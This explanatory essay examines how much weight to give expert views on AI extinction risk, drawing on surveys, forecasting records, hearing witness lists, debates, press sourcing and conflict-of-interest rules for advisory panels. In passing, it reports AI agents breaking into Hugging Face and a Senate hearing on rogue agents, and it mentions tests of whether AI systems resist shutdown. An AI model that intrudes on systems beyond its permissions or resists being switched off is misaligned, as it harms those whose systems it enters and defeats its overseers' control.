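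In the 2024 survey, about 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%. In the worst case, where every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was lower than that, those 760 would be about 4% of everyone invited. That would be a small minority, though still hundreds of published researchers, and it is very unlikely that all of the 90% who didn't reply put the risk below 10%.

So fear of an AI catastrophe extends beyond a fringe, but only a fringe is nearly certain of one. Nate Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that everyone dying is the most likely outcome. At most 26% of the AI Impacts respondents could agree with him, and probably far fewer do. LeCun, who puts the probability below 1%, is also far from the median.

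Worried researchers don't all want the same policy. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace. More respondents had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This can be consistent with a 10% median, because researchers can think an existential catastrophe is quite possible and still worry more about other things.

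### Newer and smaller surveys

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone, so readers can infer almost nothing about extinction from this result.

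The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, weeks after Coxon's announcement. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But 37.9% thought malicious use by people was the main danger of the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is too small to show whether the events of that summer had changed researchers' views.

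In November, Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a split between people who think the risk is high, those who think it is low, and those who think nobody knows enough to give a number. A survey that required a percentage would obscure this third group.

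### Whether AI researchers know about the risk

Building AI systems does not make someone good at predicting what AI will do to society. Émile Torres criticised the 2023 survey, arguing that many AI experts lack a good forecasting record, as reported in Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the survey, describe their respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as experts in AI research, not forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

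The survey answers should be read with caution. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to do every job until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Estimates of the probability of extinction may be even less stable. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people first saw the probabilities of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that respondents who have thought a lot about AI give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

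No better group of experts is available, since many AI safety researchers were worried before they entered the field. AI researchers in general may lean the other way, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace's best defence of her surveys is that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

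### Whom the public trusts

A 2025 comparison by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, as many people thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were also less divided by party than views of climate scientists, though the White House's campaign of September 2026 may have changed that.

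The Pew Research Center compared the views of the public and AI experts, also in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. If people adopted the average expert's view, they would become more optimistic about AI. But of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

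Most Americans were already worried before the events of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Thezvi reports that a year later, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". The higher figure may reflect the wording, since more people will agree that something *could pose a threat* than that it *will destroy* us. The voters Shor polled ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

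Polls on policy need the same care. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned it. Someone who only wants labels on AI-generated pictures could say yes to "regulating or slowing", and so could someone who wants all research to stop.

None of these late-2026 questions were about whom people would believe. About the closest recent polling comes is a poll Zvi Mowshowitz describes, in which the heads of AI companies were even less popular than politicians as holders of power. Such distrust doesn't necessarily make people less worried about AI, since they may conclude that reckless people are building something dangerous.

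### What forecasting tournaments found

Forecasts whose outcomes are known are a better test of competence than job titles. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought experts together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about politics and economics. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as about 3%, but that was the median for the AI experts alone. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

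By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term forecasts, and both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On this question the experts scored about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, both very poor. But a single question is weak evidence, since events with an 8.6% probability should happen about one time in twelve.

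The institute found little sign that individual forecasters who were more accurate about the short term were either more or less worried about the long term. The experts' better guesses about AI may therefore not support their higher estimate of extinction.

The institute still puts such questions to a standing panel of experts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than these experts on 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The companies' heads have therefore sometimes been more accurate about the speed of progress than more detached observers, despite their incentive to excite investors.

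Forecasting panels also make mistakes in presenting their results. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. It first wrongly reported this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

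In spring 2026, the panel also forecast how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article sums up the answer to whether AI will kill us all as "probably not", with odds that are still worrying.

### Grading advocates and sceptics by the same rules

Outsiders can grade a prediction if the speaker stated it clearly in advance, with a date and an outcome that others can check. *AI 2027* does well by these criteria. For instance, it predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best published scores that summer were about 75%.

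In early 2026 the authors graded their own predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of their less quantitative predictions were on track. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months. People who grade their own work have a reason to be generous, but the authors concluded that they had expected too much too soon, and anyone can check the benchmark scores. The scenario's most important prediction, an intelligence explosion in 2027, is not yet due.

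Other people who warn about AI have made larger forecasting errors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was not yet warning about extinction, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but the share across the software industry was lower than that.

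Several sceptics have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Yann LeCun argued in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, bet that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them that March.

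Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises claims about AI, did better. He correctly predicted that human-level general AI would not arrive in 2025 and that profits from AI models would stay modest or non-existent that year. He is hard to class as an advocate or a sceptic, because he doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI but signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

These cases are too few to rank the two sides, and they are not a fair sample, because people tend to remember the predictions that embarrass their opponents. A proper comparison would need every dated prediction each speaker made over several years, ideally with probabilities, and hardly anyone on either side has published such a list. Vague statements, such as that AI is "hitting a wall" or will "soon" be dangerous, would have to count against the speaker because they can never be proved wrong.

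### Why a good record on capabilities says little about extinction

A speaker can predict AI's capabilities very well and still be wrong about whether it will kill us. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans at almost everything by 2060. One gives such an AI a 30% chance of destroying humanity, and the other gives it 0.3%. Their estimates of the chance of extinction are then 27% and 0.27%, yet they could make identical predictions about benchmarks for decades.

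The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar disagreement when it had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Both groups thought very powerful AI was about 90% likely to exist by 2100. But the worried group began with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe by then, and the sceptics began with about 0.1%. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20%, and the sceptics' had barely changed. They disagreed mainly about how such AI would behave and how well people would respond, and scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about either.

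A decade without catastrophe would do little to settle whether advocates or sceptics are right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, a sceptic gives it 0.1%, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in the worried forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because that forecaster also thought survival was by far the most likely outcome. When Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030, they had to allow for the chance that nobody would be left to pay. Caplan therefore paid his $100 in advance, and gets back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by then.

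Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that warnings of extinction are not. This is a fair criticism of warnings that give no date or intermediate steps. But if someone says that extinction by 2030 is 99% likely, humanity's survival past that year would all but refute the claim. Many of the steps in the argument can also be tested, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off or could help an amateur make a virus.

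A speaker's record of forecasting AI capabilities matters most when their argument depends on such forecasts. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who holds this view but has repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improves has less reason to be calm. The same surprises barely affect the argument of a sceptic who expects rapid progress but thinks we could simply switch off a dangerous system.

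## Who is invited to speak at hearings, debates and in the news

A speaker's forecasting record helps only the listeners who look it up. Committees, debate organisers and editors choose the speakers most people hear on AI, and they seldom choose them mainly for accuracy.

### How committees choose witnesses

In Congress, the majority party on a committee runs the hearings and invites most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets at least one. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record lists Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher then at Harvard, as the "Minority Witness". At least two of the other witnesses came from technology trade associations.

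In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI laws. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) names three Republican witnesses, who all argued that it should. One was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He had appeared at another House hearing that May with a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce. R Street's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes their opponent at that hearing as "a witness for Democrats". When one party picks three witnesses who agree, their agreement shows what that party wants to hear, but listeners can't infer from it what most experts think.

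This way of choosing witnesses can also make expert opinion seem to change when only the committee chairman has changed. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the debate in Congress two years earlier as "far more fear-based". Part of the shift came from competition with China, which had become the main worry by 2025, but Republicans had also taken over the Senate and now decided whom to invite to its hearings. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, hearings may become more hostile to AI companies even if no researcher has changed their mind.

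Company executives have an advantage under either party, because committees need speakers who understand the systems and whom other legislators will come to hear. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Sarah West of the institute, which criticises the industry, says executives encourage this dependence by promoting the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. She also connects the friendly tone of Sam Altman's first hearing with a private dinner he had held for lawmakers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted almost 50 speakers at hearings and briefings between May and the summer recess of 2023, and hundreds of private meetings, so a witness list shows only a small part of who had access.

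### Counting the speakers

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of all AI witnesses in Congress by employer and view of the risk. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 hearings but sorts the testimony by topic and party.

The table sorts speakers from two series of Senate events, and the AI witnesses from a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, by their main listed employer. A few people could fit in more than one column. The first series is the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists all 21 witnesses. The second is the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held behind closed doors in autumn 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight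 Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the speakers.

| Event | Speakers | Companies, investors and industry groups | Universities | Unions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings | 21 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Insight Forums 2 to 7 | 105 | 40 | 15 | 11 | 39 |
| Insight Forum 8, on doomsday scenarios | 17 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Insight Forum 9, on national security | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
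| New York City Council, company staff and former employees | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Business representatives made up 57% of the witnesses at the Senate hearings and 41% of the speakers at the last eight forums. Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen" participants, but her own list has 21. Nine of them worked for technology companies and another three for media companies or their trade associations.

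The forums had a wider range of speakers because the four senators in charge, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wanted developers, users and suppliers of AI as well as academics, unions and civil rights leaders. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks for the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said he had also brought in "skeptics", by which he meant people with doubts about AI, not people who doubt that it is dangerous. A roster like this balances occupations but not necessarily opinions about catastrophe, since two professors can disagree about that more than a professor and an executive do.

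The first forum was the least balanced of those on AI in general, and it had the biggest audience. About 60% of its speakers were well-known figures from big technology companies, such as Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, and more than two-thirds of the Senate attended. Only two senators besides the hosts came for any part of the eighth forum, which was on doomsday scenarios. According to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*, the first forum excluded the press and the public, so outsiders could not judge how the executives had used their time.

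People invited to speak may get little time to do so. The fourth forum gave 16 people two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each if no senators spoke. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, told Miller she never got a second turn to explain how lending algorithms can harm communities of colour. Others in the room said the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time.

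### What the witnesses believed

Witnesses' employers are easy to count, but few witness lists record anyone's view of the risk. Signatures on the public warnings of 2023 are a rough substitute. At least five of the 21 "Oversight of AI" witnesses signed either the letter calling for a pause or the statement on extinction: Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell. These five and an IBM executive were the only witnesses at the first two hearings. Senators who attended just those two could easily have thought that nearly every expert was alarmed.

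Leach makes a different complaint, that the industry used the hearings to teach senators that AI will bring huge benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it. She also shows that some qualifications got lost. Altman said his company's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal cited curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses".

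Showing that senators got these ideas from the witnesses is harder. In one of Leach's examples, an Nvidia executive said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But by her own labels, Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker spoke first. Not all the praise came from industry, either. Russell, who also wanted a pause, gave the largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion.

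Witnesses who testify about present harms can also have a financial interest. Three of the four witnesses at the hearing on election deepfakes ran companies that offer tools for detecting them. They know the problem well, and they profit if Congress is worried about it. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's sales should discount their testimony too.

### Seventeen people and one question

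Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all 17 speakers to give, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)" (their probability of an AI catastrophe) and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a p(doom) in double digits but saw no point in seeking an exact figure, because even the odds of Russian roulette would be too high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said her p(doom) was close to the probability she gives other unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

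Russell told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that they were "almost perfectly" the people with a financial interest in AI. He was surprised that senators had asked people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

If Russell is right, the pattern is striking, but nobody outside the room can check it, and he was on one side of the argument. Financial interest may not have caused the answers, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. It also can't have affected everyone in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a senior figure, and the heads of both companies had signed the statement on extinction that May.

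The speakers also discussed whether alarm about AI was a bid for regulatory capture. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. The group included a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng, who had recently accused big companies of spreading fear to hold back open-source competitors. Perhaps their arguments were weak, or perhaps few people wanted to press such a charge with Anthropic's co-founder present.

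### The hearings of autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, safety advocates found it much easier to get invitations. thezvi reports that a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents had five witnesses: the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Daniel Kokotajlo; the law professor Paul Ohm; and Kurt Gaudette, a cybersecurity expert. One observer called the panel "stacked" as praise, but a sceptic might use the word as a complaint, since three of the five lead organisations that exist largely because of worries about advanced AI.

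The choice made sense for that subject because METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and few people outside the companies knew more about it. But a witness who can explain what the agents did in July is still only one voice among many on whether AI will end humanity. Senators who go on to ask about that should not assume that the panel represents the field on that question too.

The New York City Council's hearing on 5 October included both current and former employees of AI companies. The former employees were Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Menin wanted to pass a package of AI bills, including one that would give whistleblowers part of any fine a company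 paid.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part in the New York City Council hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta and Google chose who would represent them. Meta, Google and OpenAI sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. SpaceX's AI unit sent nobody, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

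A subpoena threat can therefore get a company to a hearing without getting the employee who knows most about a problem. The threat is also a reason to give the companies' attendance little weight. Volunteering to answer questions would have shown some confidence in their answers, but they had little choice.

Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. At most about a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey could have agreed with him. None of the three former employees was there to give the more common view. The company staff talked about the benefits of their products and their commitment to safety rather than arguing that Coxon was wrong.

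Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Yet Bourgon had told Miller almost the same thing in 2023, and his institute wants far stricter limits on AI than OpenAI does. Dwyer's answer is a reasonable argument for caution at any of those odds. Menin still had reason to be annoyed, because OpenAI knows things about its models that the council doesn't, and nobody can later show that the company's estimate was wrong if it never gives one.

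Four weeks of publicity had made Coxon an obvious witness, and reports of the hearing then gave other producers a reason to call him. No one ever had to compare his knowledge with that of a researcher who had no publicist and had not resigned.

### The Security Council

Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York hearing. The council may invite anyone it considers competent to give it information, but it cannot in practice make an American company send a particular engineer. Its members mostly read prepared statements and seldom cross-examine guests. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a co-founder of Anthropic and a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed it.

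Diplomats heard from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic in September, while councillors in New York mostly heard from policy staff. A chief executive has the most authority to commit a company, and so is the best person to ask whether it will accept inspections, but is a poor choice for an independent estimate of how dangerous its models are. The councillors, however, could interrupt their guests and compare what the companies said with what former employees said on the same day.

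### The Munk Debate

Organisers of public debates look for famous people who disagree. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won even though most of the audience still supported it.

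The result is weak evidence of what anyone learned. Suppose 1,000 people voted both times. The three-point change could mean that 30 people switched to "no" and nobody else moved. It could also mean that the debate changed many more minds, with 130 people switching to "no" and 100 to "yes". The starting point matters too, because a side with 67% of the vote has more supporters to lose than one with 33%.

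The motion was also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity could vote "yes", because 5% is a serious threat, or "no", because it probably won't happen. A speaker who persuades her to read the motion differently can change her vote without changing her estimate.

The speakers' arguments are worth hearing, but the audience vote adds almost nothing to them. Even a large, clear swing would measure how persuasive the speakers were, not whether they were right. A confident speaker with a good analogy can beat a better-informed one who keeps adding qualifications. People who buy tickets to a debate on extinction are also not representative of the public, let alone of experts.

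### Who gets quoted, and what balance requires

Journalists on a deadline tend to call people who answer quickly, have an impressive title and have given good quotations before. This favours people with a press office. In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute counted the sources in British news coverage of AI and found that about a third came from industry, roughly twice as many as from universities. The count predates ChatGPT, and there seems to be no recent one that also records what the people quoted think about AI catastrophe.

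Climate coverage is the usual example of how journalists can go wrong by balancing their sources. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural changes could explain the warming. Most climate scientists already held the first view, so reporters who followed the norm of hearing both sides misled their readers.

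In 2019, Alexander Petersen and two colleagues compared 386 prominent contrarians, who reject mainstream climate science, with 386 leading climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles across about 100,000 items of digital media. In a smaller set of mainstream outlets, the difference was only about 1%. Part of the larger gap probably came from how the team chose the groups. It picked the scientists for their citations and took many of the contrarians from lists of people active in public argument, who would be in the news more anyway.

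Safety advocates and sceptics both sometimes accuse journalists of giving their opponents the kind of false balance seen in coverage of climate science. The comparison fails in both cases because AI researchers have no consensus about catastrophe. Inviting one guest from each side therefore represents their views more fairly than it would represent those of climate scientists.

An editor's choice of two guests can affect how divided experts appear. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, so an editor could fairly pair a researcher whose estimate is just above that figure with one whose estimate is just below it. Debates more often feature people from the extremes, such as Soares and LeCun. Viewers may conclude that experts divide into two camps, when many are in the middle and unsure. The experiments on false balance suggest that a clash between two experts can also make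 disagreement seem greater than the figures justify.

### The missing third side

Researchers who study what AI is doing now also object that debates between advocates and sceptics leave them out. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who helped to write the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", both raised this objection with Politico in 2023. Congress has so little attention for technology, Venkatasubramanian said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that it gets "one shot" before it moves on. If Congress uses that chance on catastrophic risk, action on biased hiring software must wait for years.

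Politico backed up the complaint by citing a September 2023 Senate hearing where staff from RAND and CSET, both Open Philanthropy grantees, testified about long-term risks. Both may have been good witnesses, but senators who thought they were independent of each other would have wanted to know that their employers shared a funder.

The Insight Forums are evidence against a strong version of the complaint. Raji attended the first and Venkatasubramanian the second. Only one of the nine was about doomsday; others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, and the use of AI in lending, housing and health care. Unions had 11 of the 105 seats at the second through seventh forums, and civil rights groups had several more. Okezue Bell of the youth group Fidutam said that even at the doomsday forum, many speakers wanted to tackle present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, partly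 because these could grow into larger dangers.

Some people affected by AI had reason to feel overlooked. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who work with generative AI had written to Schumer because none of them had been invited. The film studios' association and the screenwriters' union were both invited, but neither could speak for an illustrator who uses the software. After two forums, the film-maker Justine Bateman could find only one artist among the 43 speakers, the president of the screenwriters' union.

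The complaint is stronger for events about extinction, such as the Munk Debate. A researcher who thinks that the chance of catastrophe is uncertain, and that governments should deal first with wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, fits neither side. If she joined the sceptics, the audience would assume she thought AI was safe. Her view also seems common, judging by how many AI Impacts respondents worried about present harms such as deepfakes. A debate on which AI problems legislators should tackle first would give her a side to argue, but it would probably sell fewer tickets than one about extinction.

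## How expert panels and evaluators handle conflicts of interest

Governments seeking expert advice on AI usually publish some rules for how experts are chosen and how they declare their interests, whereas debate organisers and editors rarely have to explain whom they invited. AI companies and their critics are now arguing over similar rules for independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models. In both cases, many of the people who know most about AI have worked for the companies that build it or taken money from them.

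### Rules for official panels

| Body | Who chooses the members | What they disclose | Who cannot serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | Financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest | UN employees, or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation |
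| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | The European Commission, after consulting member states | A public declaration of interests | Anyone who is not independent of AI providers |
| Expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate a member | The report lists members and their nominators | Each nominator decides |
| US federal advisory committees | The president or a federal agency | Their finances, if they serve as individual experts | Individual experts, on matters that affect their finances, unless an official grants a waiver |

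The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, publishes a yearly summary of the evidence on AI. Its members need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the Secretary-General must also balance the membership by region and sex. Working for an AI company does not disqualify anyone. In February 2026, 40 people were appointed from more than 2,600 candidates. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The United States voted against the list, although two American professors were on it.

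The EU has stricter rules for its expert panel on AI. Members need up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI and must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This makes sense because the panel can formally warn the Commission's AI Office that a particular model is dangerous, which could lead to action against the model's maker. But the AI Act sets no waiting period for people who have just left a company, and it has no specific rules on donors. A researcher whose whole salary comes from Coefficient Giving could count as independent of AI companies under the Act, but a sceptic would still want to know about the grant.

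Governments can choose anyone for the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks that Yoshua Bengio chairs. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer science professor, and the EU nominated Juha Heikkilä, a Commission official. These members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says, so Bengio's position matters more than any nominee's. He signed both of the main public warnings of 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with early support from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. All of this is public, but a reader may still think a co-chair who had signed neither warning would have made the report more persuasive to sceptics.

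American law relies more on balance. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to the committee's work. A criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to members who serve as individual experts, but an official can let an expert take part despite a conflict if the committee's need for the expert outweighs it. Other members openly represent an industry, a union or some other group, and the law doesn't expect them to be impartial. Congress never defined "fairly balanced", and federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement.

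### The president's science council

President Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The 1972 law covers this council. In March 2026 the White House named its first 13 members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Marc Andreessen, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. They also included Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell, and Lisa Su, who runs chip maker AMD.

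These eight people run, founded or invest in companies that sell AI or the chips, servers and data centres it needs. David Sacks also serves on the council. None of the 13 is known for work on catastrophic AI risk, and only the physicist John Martinis, who works on quantum computing, is best known as an academic researcher.

The council's members know the AI business well, but most of them would lose money if the government slowed it down, and several have publicly dismissed the danger. Their assurance that the risk is small would therefore be weak evidence, much weaker than a call from them for strict limits. A fairly balanced council could have written a reassuring report that people outside the industry had reason to believe.

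### What drug committees reveal about industry ties

Researchers have tested whether industry ties change what panel members conclude, which a roster alone can't show, by studying the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. They chose these committees because the members declare their interests and then vote in public.

In a 2006 *JAMA* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest, but only about 1% of members stood aside because of one. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long criticised the drug industry's influence, but the findings gave that criticism only limited support. Conflicts were weakly related to votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict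 would have made most of the votes studied somewhat less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the result at any meeting.

In 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied a longer record, covering 15 years of votes by almost 1,400 committee members. She separated people with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review from people who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who had sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, those ratios would raise the chance to about 60% and 83%. She found no such bias among members with ties to several companies.

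The two studies are compatible. On a committee of 12, one member whose chance of voting yes rises from 50% to 60% adds only a tenth of a vote on average, which will seldom change the result. Neither study proves that money caused the bias, since a doctor who already admires a company's drugs is more likely to become its adviser. Someone judging that doctor's vote should give it less weight whether the bias came from the money or preceded it.

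Ties to many companies seem less harmful, possibly because a consultant with five clients depends less on each of them and might annoy the other four by favouring one. Another possible reason is that companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who have reputations to protect. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may judge a dispute between them more fairly than one who has worked only with Anthropic.

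But this reasoning works only when the companies' interests conflict. On a drug committee, a vote for one company's product may hurt its rivals. Government limits on AI development could lose nearly all AI companies money, so ties to five of them might add up instead of cancelling out. The members of Trump's council have interests in many competing companies, few of which would gain from a general slowdown.

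### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Regulators, investors and reporters increasingly rely on evaluators' findings, though evaluators don't usually vote. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose independence Bak-Coleman questioned, has written AEF-1, a standard for such work. SecureBio, a member that tests whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, explains how it applies the standard's main conditions.

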